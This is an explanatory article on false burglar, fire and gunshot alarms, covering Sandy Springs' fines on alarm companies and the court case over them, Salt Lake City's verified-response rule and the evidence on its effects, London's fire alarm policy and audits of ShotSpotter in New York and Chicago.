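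Spokane police were also dealing with an armed standoff that morning, so a store that had paid might have waited too. But an unpaid fine is weak evidence of whether the next alarm is real. In 2014, 127 of the city's 4,100 burglar alarms were valid, about 3 percent, and there is no sign that the rate is lower for people who are behind on their bills. A police spokeswoman said officers would still respond if a resident or employee called 911. That doesn't help a closed shop whose owner is asleep at home, the situation burglar alarms are meant for.

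The same thing can happen over paperwork, as with the expired permit in Sacramento that CBS News reported. Some cities are reconsidering these rules. The City of Fresno's *ID 26-15* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the California city deleted a section of its code that limited police response after a set number of false alarms, because the section could conflict with police policy.

### Sandy Springs bills the companies

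In July 2017, after five years of fining users, the Sandy Springs council decided to fine the alarm companies. Within a two-year period, the fine was $25 for the first false alarm, $250 for the second and third, and $500 for each one after that. After the fourth at one property, police and fire crews would not respond to its alarm for a year. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia Electronic Life Safety & System Association v. City of Sandy Springs* (2020), the ordinance also counted a request for police or fire crews as a false alarm if the company cancelled it because there was no emergency.

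Many companies didn't pay their fines. By April 2018, Sandy Springs had fined them about $475,000 and received $156,000, according to Kass and Northam (2018), in *Sandy Springs will not answer calls from dozens of alarm companies*. The city then announced that it would stop answering burglar alarms from 39 companies, including ADT, though it would still respond to fire alarms, panic buttons and direct 911 calls. Within about ten days, only five companies were still refusing to pay, according to Northam (2018), in *Sandy Springs reduces fines, extends appeal window for false alarms*.

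But the threat worked by putting customers at risk, including some who had never had a false alarm. In May 2018 the council required suspended companies to warn their customers. It also cut the second fine to $150 and gave companies 30 days to appeal instead of 10.

### The lawsuit and the speeding ticket

Two alarm companies and a trade association sued in March 2018, arguing that the fines were irrational and violated their right to due process. A federal district court dismissed the case that December, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, upheld the dismissal in July 2020.

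The appeals court applied the rational basis test, under which an economic regulation stands if a legislature could conceivably have had a legitimate reason for it. The court found several reasons to fine the companies. They can train their customers, drop those who repeatedly set off false alarms, write contracts that deal with false alarms, and pass the fines on. Billing a few companies is also simpler and cheaper than billing every owner. The court compared the fines to a Chicago ordinance that fines a car's owner when the car runs a red light, even if somebody else was driving. The owner can refuse to lend the car again or make the driver pay.

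The companies objected that the city fined them even when they cancelled a request at once and nobody went out. The court answered that a rule can be broader than it needs to be and still be rational. It didn't rule on whether the appeals process was fair, because the companies had never used it.

The test is only whether the council could reasonably have thought the fines might work, so none of this means that they did work or were good policy.

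The industry's main objection was that the policy was unfair. John Loud, who runs an alarm company, compared it to "sending someone's speeding ticket to Ford." Sandy Springs police chief Ken DeSimone replied that Loud had bought a Ford that had broken down and wanted the city to fix it (Brasch, 2021, *Bill causes Sandy Springs, Brookhaven to rethink false alarm law*).

The Ford comparison leaves out that a monitoring company decides whether to ask for police, while Ford has no part in a driver's decision to speed. The police chief in neighbouring Brookhaven, which copied the policy, made this point to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The comparison is stronger for a customer who keeps opening the wrong door and doesn't answer the phone. The company could drop that customer, but if it doesn't, it can make both of the calls that Georgia law requires and still get a $500 bill for carelessness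 it can't prevent.

### Did the company fines reduce false alarms?

Alarm calls in Sandy Springs fell by 87 percent in three years.

| Year | Alarm calls | Change | Fines charged | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9,802 | | $209,920 | Company fines began late in the year |
| 2018 | 6,955 | −29% | $636,385 | Company fines all year; 39 companies threatened with suspension |
| 2019 | 3,544 | −49% | $418,341 | Verified response from 19 June |
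| 2020 | 1,248 | −65% | $115,800 | Verified response all year |

Most of the drop in false alarms came after verified response began in June 2019. In about the first month of that rule, they were 77 percent lower than in the previous 30 days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The company fines applied before and after the rule began, so they can't explain a drop that sudden.

The 29 percent fall in alarm calls in 2018 is therefore the best estimate of the fines' own effect, but it is a poor one. Companies had other reasons to call less that year, because the city threatened in the spring to ignore calls from 39 companies and the council approved verified response in June. A SIAC official also said that some companies avoided the city. In 2019 police put the 2018 total at 8,000 calls, which would make the fall only 18 percent.

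Brookhaven is a better test in one respect, because its officers kept answering unverified alarms unless the company had left a fine unpaid for more than 30 days. The city passed its ordinance in December 2017 but didn't fine anyone until the end of 2018, and false alarms did not slow in 2018, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Brookhaven Takes Sandy Springs Lead, Will Fine Dealers for False Alarms*. They fell from 3,949 in 2015 to 1,798 in 2020. The timing suggests the fines mattered more than the ordinance's other requirements, such as registration, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, when many alarm users were at home.

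Brookhaven's figures also suggest that the fines did not make companies better at telling real alarms from false ones. Real alarms stayed between 5 and 9 percent of the total, which implies about 210 to 390 real alarms in 2015 and about 95 to 180 in 2020. So police heard about fewer real incidents as well as fewer false ones. Burglary may have fallen, or companies may have held back some alarms worth reporting, as the earlier theory predicts when the sender pays for mistakes and gains little from being right.

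Joseph Gullett, a state representative, told Brasch that a constituent with a business in Sandy Springs had an alarm company that wouldn't call police for fear of a fine. The account is second-hand, and Gullett sponsored the bill to end the policy. The general manager of Loud's company said in 2019 that his staff were declining requests for police "even when the customer requests it", but by then unverified alarms were no longer eligible for a response, so the fine may not have been the reason. A police captain told the council that month that there were no reports of officers failing to attend an actual crime.

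### Georgia bans most company fines

Gullett's bill passed, and Governor Brian Kemp signed it on 3 May 2021, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Gov. Brian Kemp Signs Georgia False Alarm Law* (2021). Under the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 465* (2021), a city can fine an alarm company for a false alarm only in three situations:

- The company made an error.
- The company installed the system badly.
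- The company cannot show that it made the verification calls that state law requires.

Otherwise the city may fine the user. This is close to the False Alarm Reduction Association's template, except that Georgia cities can no longer choose to go further.

The bill defines a false alarm as one that leads to a request for police, so it does not seem to protect companies from fines for false fire alarms. Those alarms accounted for most of the spending Sandy Springs reported.

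SIAC lists California, Florida, New Jersey, Texas, Tennessee and Iowa as having similar laws. If those laws are as close to Georgia's as SIAC suggests, cities in some of the largest states cannot repeat the experiment.

Before the signing, Mayor Rusty Paul said that Sandy Springs would adjust its policy but keep requiring verification, and the city kept that requirement. In June, the City of Sandy Springs (2021) issued dispatch guidelines that told companies not to request police for an unverified burglar alarm. A company that says it has audio or video evidence must send a clip within 24 hours or risk a further fine. The council had set those fines at $250, $500 and $1,000 in November 2019, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Sandy Springs City Council approves to charge additional fines* (2019).

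The status of the ordinary fines is less clear. In December 2026, the city's alarm page still said that Sandy Springs bills companies, not users, for false alarms. That seems to conflict with the state law unless the company was at fault. The page may be out of date, or the city may be treating any request made for an unverified alarm as the company's error, which would bring many of the fines under the law's exceptions.

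### Are the fines a way to raise money?

The companies that sued Sandy Springs said the real purpose of the fines was to raise revenue. The court did not have to decide whether this was true, because one legitimate reason for the fines was enough, but the city's own figures give the claim some support.

In 2016 the city counted 9,292 false police alarms, which cost it $117,943, or about $13 each. That covers about half an hour of an officer's time at $27 an hour and probably leaves out vehicles and dispatchers. Even if the full cost were five times higher, it would be well below a $250 fine. According to the city's alarm page, the fines are meant to recover the cost of responding. The burglar alarm fines were many times that cost, but even the top fine for a false fire alarm was less than the $650 the city estimated each one cost.

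The city charged $636,385 in fines in 2018, its highest annual total. That June it approved the verification rule, which cut fines by 82 percent within two years. This fits the revenue explanation badly, because a council that wanted the money would not have approved the rule.

Elsewhere, fines have mostly not covered the cost of false alarms. Little Rock collected $67,000 in the first seven months of its new ordinance, down from $122,010 a year earlier. That is about $18 per false alarm, against the $96 the city said each one cost. Memphis gives the fine money to its police and fire departments, and an administrator expected the police share to fall about $100,000 short of what the police had spent. In Brookhaven, auditors found that more than 58 percent of the $70,250 in fines the city issued between January and November 2020 was still uncollected. The city had put its false alarm costs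 at $194,815 for the year to July 2017. Montgomery County is an exception, as its fees bring in about half a million dollars a year more than the programme costs to run, though that cost may leave out officers' time.

Permit fees bring in money more reliably than fines, because every registered owner pays, including those whose alarms never misfire. San Diego used to charge households $100.25 for a two-year permit. It cut that to $10 a year after a state ballot measure against hidden taxes, a grand jury report and a city audit, according to the San Diego Reader's *San Diego alarm system changed*.

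Some police departments have come to rely on income from alarm fees and fines. When Anchorage, Alaska, replaced its $25 annual registration fee with a one-time $50 fee and began resetting each home's false alarm count every January, police worried about losing up to $265,000, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Anchorage Police Not Thrilled With Revised Alarm Ordinance*.

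## What happened where police and fire services stopped attending unverified alarms

Alarm calls in Sandy Springs fell fastest after the city stopped answering unverified burglar alarms. Salt Lake City had adopted the same rule, called verified response, in December 2000. Its records of alarms, burglaries and police response times from before and after the change are the best available evidence of the rule's effects.

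### How Salt Lake City got there

Salt Lake City also tried fines first. It began requiring permits and fining repeat offenders in 1981, according to the city police department's *The False Alarm Solution*, which covers the period up to the new rule's first nine months. In 1994 the city introduced a $100 fine after four free alarms. False alarms fell 16 percent in the first year and rose 13 percent in the second. In 1999 police spent nearly $500,000 on false alarms, and the city collected $150,000 in fines. The department thought most false alarms came from new owners who had not learned to use their systems, and those owners could make four mistakes before paying a fine.

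The department then asked local guard firms whether they would check alarms instead. Nine agreed and estimated they could arrive in 3 to 15 minutes, while police were taking 40. The council passed the new rule four to two.

Private guards do most of the checking. Police offered them a three-hour course on how to observe and report without going inside or trying to catch anyone. If a guard finds an open door or a broken window, police treat the call as a possible burglary in progress and give it top priority. Under the old system, the alarm would have waited with other low-priority calls.

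Police still answer panic, hold-up and duress alarms. The first false police response in a year costs the owner $50 and the next costs $100. The charge then rises by $100 each time until it reaches $400, where it stays. A guard's mistaken call to police also counts.

Owners pay about $35 for each guard visit, or about $5 a month on their monitoring bill. Most owners never had enough false alarms to be fined under the old system, so for them the $60 a year replaced a free service. The police department presented the change as a saving because the old fine was $100.

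### Fewer alarms and faster police

These figures come from the police records that Blackstone and colleagues collected. The response time runs from dispatch to arrival and covers the most urgent calls of every kind.

| Year | Alarm responses | Valid alarms | Burglaries | Response time, urgent calls (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 | 2,831 | 10:03 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 2,244 | 9:02 |
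| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 2,169 | 12:04 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 2,209 | 11:12 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 2,512 | 5:32 |
| 2005 | 577 | 5 | 2,172 | 4:10 |
| 2010 | 461 | 6 | 2,177 | 4:47 |
| 2016 | 350 | not given | 1,727 | 6:08 |

Alarm responses in Salt Lake City fell by 90 percent in a year, and the rule against attending unverified alarms is the only plausible cause. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* puts the first-year saving at 8,482 officer hours, worth $508,920.

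The effect on other calls is harder to judge. Blackstone and colleagues emphasise that response times to urgent calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002. But they fell by only 52 seconds in 2001, when nearly all of the alarm calls disappeared, and then halved in 2002, when alarm responses barely changed. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adjust its planning.

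Other changes could also have affected response times. Road builders widened Interstate 15 to ten lanes and rebuilt two other highways during the period, and the city hosted the Winter Olympics in February 2002. The department may also have changed how it measured response times, since its own reports disagree. The 2001 account says urgent response times fell from five minutes to three, while the later *Verified Response* puts the improvement at "nearly one minute". Response times were also unusually slow in 2000, so comparisons with that year overstate the rule's effect. GPS in patrol cars may explain some of the low times from 2007 onwards, but it came too late to explain the drop in 2002.

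The number of patrol officers fell from 239 in 2000 to 198 in 2001, which should have slowed responses. Answering fewer alarms probably helped the department cope with that cut, even if it didn't halve response times by itself.

### What happened to the valid alarms

Valid alarms fell from 64 in 2000 to 5 in 2001, but this probably does not mean that police no longer hear about 59 burglaries a year.

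The 898 alarms that police answered in 2001 were mostly panic, hold-up and duress alarms. When a guard confirmed a break-in, police dispatched officers to a possible burglary, so the call probably no longer counted as an alarm response. Police also credited guards' checks with six burglary arrests in the rule's first nine months, more than the number of valid alarms in all of 2001.

Six arrests in nine months is also slightly better than the five police made from alarms in all of 1999, though the numbers are too small to show a real improvement. Neither the department nor Blackstone and colleagues report how many break-ins guards confirmed, or how many they missed because they arrived late, saw nothing from outside, or never went. Even if all 59 missing alarms had been burglaries that police never heard about, they would equal less than 3 percent of the burglaries recorded that year.

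About 99 percent of the alarms police still answer are false, which is no better than the rate for the alarms they stopped answering. At $60 a response, police spent about $10,800 per valid alarm in 2001, up from about $8,850 the year before. Answering these alarms can still make sense if a person in danger justifies much more police effort than a broken window does.

### Did burglary fall?

Comparing burglaries before and after the rule would not show what caused a change, because burglary rises and falls for many reasons. Blackstone and colleagues used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison city out of several real ones. It works like this:

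1. Collect data on the city that changed its policy and on a "donor pool" of cities that did not. Only nine other cities could supply at least ten years of alarm data.
2. Give each donor city a weight, so that the weighted average matches Salt Lake City before the change. They matched on population, police numbers, unemployment, income and the number of free alarm responses, and on alarms and burglaries in 1998 and 2000.
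3. Follow the weighted average after 2000. It estimates what would have happened in Salt Lake City without the rule.
4. Subtract. The gap between the real city and the synthetic one is the estimated effect.

The synthetic city for alarms was 56 percent Asheville and 22 percent Fayetteville, both in North Carolina, with smaller shares of Honolulu, Orlando and Leawood, Kansas. The one for burglaries was mostly Evansville, Indiana (41 percent), Stockton, California (27 percent), and Orlando (24 percent).

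The average gap was 8,253 fewer alarm responses a year (87 percent of the 2000 total) and 560 fewer burglaries a year (26 percent). The burglary result would matter much more if it were right, since the alarm result only confirms what the raw numbers already show.

Recorded burglaries in Salt Lake City rose by 16 percent in the first two years, and from 2001 to 2016 they averaged about 2,070 a year, only 4 percent below the 2000 level. Most of the estimated 26 percent reduction therefore comes from the increase in the synthetic city, where burglaries must have averaged about 2,630 a year, a fifth more than in 2000. The estimate depends on the assumption that Salt Lake City would otherwise have had the same increase.

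There are several reasons to doubt it:

- The data include only three years before the rule, and two of those were used for matching. Blackstone and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic city does not fit the real one closely in those years, though it fits better for burglaries than for alarms.
- Some of the alarm data are estimates. Fayetteville had no figures for three years and Honolulu none for 1998 and 1999, so the researchers filled the gaps from other years.
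- Burglaries had already dropped sharply before the rule. Blackstone and colleagues note a fall of 43 percent between 1996 and 2016, but about two-thirds of it happened by 2000.
- Burglaries peaked in 2002, the same year that response times halved. The explanation offered is that burglars take time to learn that police have become faster, which is possible but hard to test.

Blackstone and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis for each donor city as if it had adopted the rule in 2001. If cities that changed nothing show equally large gaps, the method is picking up noise. Leawood, one of the nine donor cities, had a larger burglary gap than Salt Lake City, but it had that gap before 2001 too, and it is a small suburb that probably doesn't belong in the comparison. Without Leawood, Salt Lake City has the largest gap of the nine remaining cities. Chance alone would produce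 that ranking about 11 percent of the time, and researchers usually want 5 percent or less.

Blackstone and colleagues then ran ordinary regressions on the same ten cities and estimated that burglaries fell by 7 to 23 percent, though in one version the effect could have been chance. They write that they "do not claim causation".

The fall in new alarm permits would, if anything, have made burglary worse, since alarms deter burglars. But some of that fall may come from owners installing alarms without registering them, because the city has no penalty for failing to register and owners have less reason to register an alarm that police won't answer.

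Burglars may also have moved elsewhere. Between 1999 and 2004, burglary rates fell in three of the six counties around Salt Lake County and rose in the other three. That comparison leaves out the rest of Salt Lake County, where displaced burglars would have had the least distance to travel.

The police department's own conclusion in 2001, that the rule "made no significant impact on the number of burglaries", was more modest and fits the data better. Police stopped answering more than 8,000 alarms a year with no obvious harm, which is a strong result even if burglary didn't fall.

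### Other cities that adopted the rule

Blackstone and colleagues obtained figures from eight of the communities that had adopted verified response.

| City | Rule began | False alarms, year before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | September 2004 | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | December 2000 | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, Washington | October 2004 | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
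| Dallas, Texas | March 2006 | 57,307 | 31,358 (one year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | January 2004 | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | June 2004 | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | December 2004 | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | May 2004 | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

All four cities with the smallest declines are in Colorado. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that these cities gave owners a longer grace period or did not fine them at all, so owners had little reason to hire guards. A senior police official in Broomfield told the researchers that the city rarely fines anyone.

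Broomfield's habit of answering alarms when officers aren't busy probably explains more. The table counts alarms that reach police, and that number should fall sharply when a department refuses to attend unverified alarms, whether or not it fines anyone. If the number falls by only 7 percent, police are probably still attending them. The fines would then matter mostly for the alarms police still answer. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

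Other countries have gone further. Most alarms in South Africa were once connected directly to the police, who now require a private company to attend first.

### What the alarm industry says

The industry objects partly on grounds of safety and partly on grounds of fairness. Bill LaRochelle, who worked for an alarm company in Salt Lake City, made both arguments in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (2006). In a poll of the city's voters paid for by an industry foundation, 65 percent thought police should answer alarms without waiting for someone to verify a crime, and only 10 percent felt more protected under the new rule. Almost three-quarters of business owners said that, other things being equal, they would not locate in a city that didn't guarantee an immediate police response.

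An immediate response wasn't available before the rule either. The column doesn't mention whether the pollsters told people this, or told them that 99 percent of the alarms were false.

LaRochelle also pointed out that the city had 15,530 property crimes in 2000 and 15,859 in 2005, while property crime was falling nationally. These figures are a fair reply to claims that the rule cut crime, but they are weak evidence that it caused harm, because burglaries, the crime the rule was most likely to affect, were almost identical in the two years (2,169 and 2,172).

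Dallas, Madison and San Jose dropped their verified-response rules because businesses and homeowners opposed them, according to *Seattle's Lesson on Verified Response* (Margulies, 2025), a column for SIAC, the alarm industry's trade body. An earlier headline in SDM, the magazine that ran the column, linked San Jose's decision to a spike in burglaries. Burglaries can spike for other reasons, but a police chief who has stopped responding to unverified alarms will find that hard to explain to shopkeepers.

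Margulies mainly argues that a small share of sites cause most false alarms. In four regions, an average of 87 percent of alarm users caused no police dispatch in a year. SIAC therefore supports verified response only for customers with multiple false alarms, according to Fox News.

The industry's proposal would reduce the number of alarms by removing the worst offenders from the queue. The remaining alarms would not be much more likely to be real, because the base rate of burglary would be as low as before.

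### Pittsburgh and Seattle

Two larger cities adopted the rule in 2024. Before Pittsburgh did, its police checked their 2023 records and found nearly 9,100 burglar alarm calls, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*. Of those, 39 led to a police report, and six involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. Officers spent nearly 4,200 hours on all the calls, or about 700 hours for each of the six.

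Pittsburgh's rule is looser than Salt Lake City's. Police still answer unverified alarms at priority sites such as government and medical buildings. They also count several alarms in sequence as enough evidence, since a burglar moving through a building would trip one sensor after another. Owners get two free false alarms and then pay a fee. One address had accounted for 81 calls.

Police did not respond faster to other urgent calls in the first year. Burdelski's *Audits flag longer response times for Pittsburgh police, EMS* reports that the average response time for the most urgent calls rose by four seconds in 2024, to 8 minutes 15 seconds. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the rule covered only part of 2024 and 4,200 hours, about what two officers work in a year, is too little to change a whole city's average.

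Seattle's police chief announced on 13 September 2024 that police would stop responding to unverified alarms from 1 October, according to Bosch (2024), in *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns*. The city now requires audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness, and a motion sensor is not enough. Margulies complained that the alarm industry and its 65,000 local customers got less than a month's warning and no council hearing.

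Seattle is giving up more than Pittsburgh by not attending unverified alarms. Its 911 centre received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and just under 4 percent led to an arrest or a report, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. That could be as many as 500 incidents a year, compared with 39 in Pittsburgh. Some of those reports may describe only damage that officers found afterwards, which owners can still report the next morning.

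Seattle also bills alarm companies instead of users, as Sandy Springs did. A company pays $115 for each false burglar alarm that officers attend and $230 for a false panic, duress or robbery alarm, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. Companies commonly pass the charge on to the customer. They have a reason to check alarms before calling police, because an alarm does not count as false if a person who was at the site or watched video from it asked for police, even if officers find nothing.

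Burglaries in Seattle fell by 18 percent in 2025, the first full year of the rule, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026). Overall crime also fell by 18 percent and car theft by 24 percent, so the rule probably had little to do with the drop in burglaries. Still, the drop is some evidence that burglars did not take advantage of the rule in large numbers. The review contains no figures on alarms.

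### Fire alarms in London

Fire services face a similar problem with automatic fire alarms, which call for a crew when a detector goes off, without anyone reporting a fire. London Fire Brigade attended about 52,000 false alarms from these systems in the year to March 2024, according to its *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024). Fewer than 1 percent of automatic alarms signalled a real fire.

English fire services have only a narrow power to charge for false alarms. Under the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004, as amended in 2011, a fire authority can bill for a false alarm only if the building is not a home, the equipment malfunctioned or was badly installed, and the problem is persistent. London began billing for repeated false alarms under this power in 2014.

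Many false alarms are not covered by the law. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* lists the common causes as faulty systems, bad installation, cooking, and people setting off the alarm by hand. The law covers the first two but not cooking. The Brigade put the cost of its 37,000 false alarm calls in 2022/23 at around £7 million, or about £190 each. Nearly half of the calls came from commercial buildings.

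Since 29 October 2024, London fire crews have not attended automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings between 7am and 8.30pm unless a person also reports a fire. Almost every other British fire service already had a policy to reduce these visits.

London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* exempts many buildings, and crews still attend alarms there at any hour:

- Places where people sleep, such as homes, hospitals, care homes, hotels, student halls and prisons.
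- Schools and nurseries.
- Listed heritage buildings.
- Sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances.
- Other buildings that the Brigade considers publicly significant, which it decides case by case.

The exemptions and the hours make sense if the aim is to have someone on site who can check the alarm. In an office at noon, staff can look for smoke and phone 999 at no cost. At night the office is empty, and in a hotel the guests may be asleep. Burglar alarms are harder to verify because they mostly go off when nobody is there, so someone has to pay for a guard or a camera.

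In 2025 the Brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarms, 34 percent of all its incidents. This was about 9 percent fewer than the 52,000 in 2023/24, although the two totals may not include exactly the same types of incident. Both include homes and other exempt buildings, so neither shows what happened in the buildings the rule covers.

The fall is smaller than might be expected from the rule. If nearly half of false alarms come from commercial buildings and the rule applies for 13.5 hours a day, it should cover at least a quarter of all false alarms, and a larger share if alarms are more common in working hours. The exemptions probably account for much of the difference, because hotels, hospitals and schools have large alarm systems. Some callers may also confirm a fire when there is none.

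The biggest risk is a fire that starts in an empty part of a building and grows before anyone calls. The Brigade's pages on the policy give no count of fires that crews reached late for this reason. If slightly less than 1 percent of automatic alarms in the buildings covered are real, they could signal dozens of fires a year, though in most of them someone would presumably notice and call. A proper evaluation would compare the damage in those fires with the damage in similar fires before October 2024.

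### Cheaper ways to check

An operator can check a camera in seconds, without the $35 cost of a guard visit. Cameras are now common enough that Seattle accepts video as proof.

Police can also check alarms themselves. Some American departments, beginning with Chula Vista, California, in 2018, send a drone ahead of officers to see what is happening. A drone can show a broken window or a person on the roof, but not a burglar who is already inside with the door shut. Taxpayers again pay for the check, though a drone flight takes less time than a visit by two officers.

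The alarm industry responded with AVS-01, a scale that grades each burglar alarm by the evidence behind it. According to TMA (2025), the trade association for monitoring companies, the company does not call police at level 0 because the evidence shows they are not needed. For example, the owner may have cancelled the alarm in an app, or the video may show a cat. At level 1, the company calls police without much evidence either way. Higher levels require more evidence, up to a confirmed threat to someone's life at level 4.

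If the owner hasn't cancelled the alarm, the operator reviews video or audio, then data from the alarm system, and asks for police only if there is still doubt. TMA says that well-run monitoring centres grade about 90 percent of some types of alarm at level 0. New software will let companies send the level to the 911 centre with the alarm, so a dispatcher can send officers to a level 3 alarm before a level 1 alarm.

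Screening on that scale could greatly increase the share of alarms reaching police that are real. Suppose 3 of every 100 alarms that reach police are real, and monitoring companies screen out 90 of the false ones. Police would get 10 alarms, 3 of them real, and would have good reason to respond quickly. The actual gain would be smaller, because TMA's 90 percent includes alarms that companies would have cancelled after a phone call anyway.

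Cameras also produce false alerts. An article in the same TMA magazine estimates that a traditional camera system can generate more than 10,000 alerts a day, and that AI software can cut this to four to six per camera. A building with 20 cameras would still have about 100 alerts a day for a person to check or more software to dismiss.

The weakness of the scale is that companies grade their own alarms. TMA recommends that managers track five numbers:

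- the share of alarms at level 0
- the number that operators move from level 1 to level 0
- how often operators make the required phone calls
- how many dispatches find nothing
- how many operators have completed retraining

When an operator wrongly grades a real burglary at level 0, the first of these improves and none of the others gets worse. TMA suggests reviewing 5 to 10 percent of alarms each week, which might catch some of these mistakes, but the surest way to find them would be to match level 0 alarms against burglaries that owners later report to police.

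## Gunshot detectors: natural experiments and audits

Gunshot detectors resemble monitored burglar alarms in that a company's staff decide which signals reach police. But the detectors aren't tied to anyone's premises, so there is no alarm user to fine. A city buys the alerts from the company and sends its own officers to check them.

The best-known system is ShotSpotter, which operates in more than 150 cities. Its maker used to have the same name and is now SoundThinking.

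### From a bang to a patrol car

An alert passes through four steps:

1. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up a loud bang. Software works out where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone, and flags it if it resembles gunfire.
2. An employee at the company's review centre listens to the recording and looks at the sound wave. Reviewers dismiss most recordings.
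3. If the employee thinks the sound was gunfire, the company sends police the location and the number of shots, and notes any sign of several shooters or automatic weapons.
4. Police dispatch officers to the spot.

In New York in June 2023, the company took 43 seconds on average to send an alert. Chicago dispatchers gave alerts the same priority as 911 calls about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the alert's location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes.

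Police give burglar alarms a low priority because most are false, but more is at stake in a shooting. If getting officers to a shooting quickly were worth $100,000 to the public, a $100 response would break even if one alert in a thousand was real. That calculation leaves out the other 911 calls those officers could have answered.

### What the city pays for

Cities pay an annual subscription based on the area covered. New York paid $45.4 million between August 2014 and June 2023. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract covering 100 square miles in 12 of its 22 police districts.

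Taxpayers outside a city sometimes help pay for its gunshot detectors. The City of Sacramento's *Gunfire Detection System* (2025) lists $491,879 in federal grant money and $314,600 from the city for its contract, so the federal government pays about 61 percent.

The city also pays the officers who respond. Chicago had about 70 alerts a day, which took up roughly 75 hours of officers' time.

### How the contract defines accuracy

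New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, apart from silenced guns and small calibres, and to locate it within 25 metres. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the formula:

*performance rate = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)*

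The formula counts every alert as a success, so a false alert raises the rate. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, which gave a rate of 78 percent. It could have reached 90 percent either by catching 17 of those shootings or by sending 165 more alerts about fireworks. The audit does not suggest that the company did the latter.

An error counts against the company's accuracy rate only if the police report it. If they learn of a shooting from a 911 call or a patrol officer and had no alert, they tell the company. A shooting that the microphones miss and nobody reports doesn't lower the rate.

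If a borough's rate is below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit for two weeks of that borough's fees, about 15 percent of the quarter's cost. False alerts never reduce the fee. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) calls this a significant incentive to over-report.

The company is in a similar position to the bank in Takáts's model, which pays a fine for missing a crime but nothing for reporting an innocent customer. The company does have a commercial reason to avoid false alerts, since a city that gets too many may cancel its contract. But a city can only make that decision if it knows how many alerts are false.

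The company's public claims do little to show how many alerts are false. In a reply to the auditors, SoundThinking (2024) called the 90 percent target an "accuracy rate", although a system could meet it even if most of its alerts were false. ShotSpotter (2021) claimed 97 percent accuracy across all its customers in 2019, with false positives below 0.5 percent. The company could get a rate that low only by counting nearly all unconfirmed alerts as real gunfire.

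### What officers found in New York and Chicago

The New York auditors matched alerts to what officers recorded at the scene in June 2023.

| Officers' conclusion | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

Officers spent about 427 hours on the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, counting only one officer per alert. In the eight months the auditors sampled, the share of confirmed alerts ranged from 8 to 20 percent.

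Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no matching 911 call. So police answered about 28 alerts for each confirmed shooting that they would not have heard about from a caller. New York's three-year renewal cost $22 million, or about $611,000 a month. That is about $18,500 for each of those 33 shootings, not counting officers' time. The alerts may have had other benefits, such as getting police to the other 89 shootings sooner.

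The subscription probably costs New York more money than the wasted trips. At $160 each, the highest estimate for a burglar alarm response, the 818 trips that confirmed nothing would have cost about $131,000. Gunshot alerts take longer, so the true figure may be higher.

Chicago's results were similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

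Some of the burden fell on people near the alerts. Officers documented stopping 1,740 people after 1,056 alerts, and fewer than two in ten of those stops turned up a gun. The inspector general also found reports in which officers explained a stop by citing how often alerts occurred in the area, not a particular alert. An unreliable alert could therefore make people in the neighbourhood look more suspicious long after officers had left.

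### Why an unconfirmed alert may not be false

A gunshot, like a firework, can leave nothing for officers to find. A revolver keeps its spent cartridges, a bullet can land in a garden, and everyone involved may have left before police arrive.

If New York's officers labelled their alerts correctly, between 13 and 95 percent of the June 2023 alerts were real gunfire. The audit can't narrow that range much. The police department told the auditors that investigators sometimes confirm a shooting later, but it doesn't track how often. Some confirmed alerts may also be false, because the department counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and a caller can mistake a firework for a gunshot.

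Both sides count the unconfirmed alerts in their own favor. The company treats them as gunfire in its false-positive figure. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, said that the system sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time, but officers had established such a cause for only 5 percent of alerts.

The same problem affects a statistic that supporters often cite, that only about 12 percent of gunfire leads to a 911 call. It comes from a study that used ShotSpotter's own detections as its measure of gunfire. If half of those detections were not gunfire, and callers reported only real shots, the true figure would be about 24 percent.

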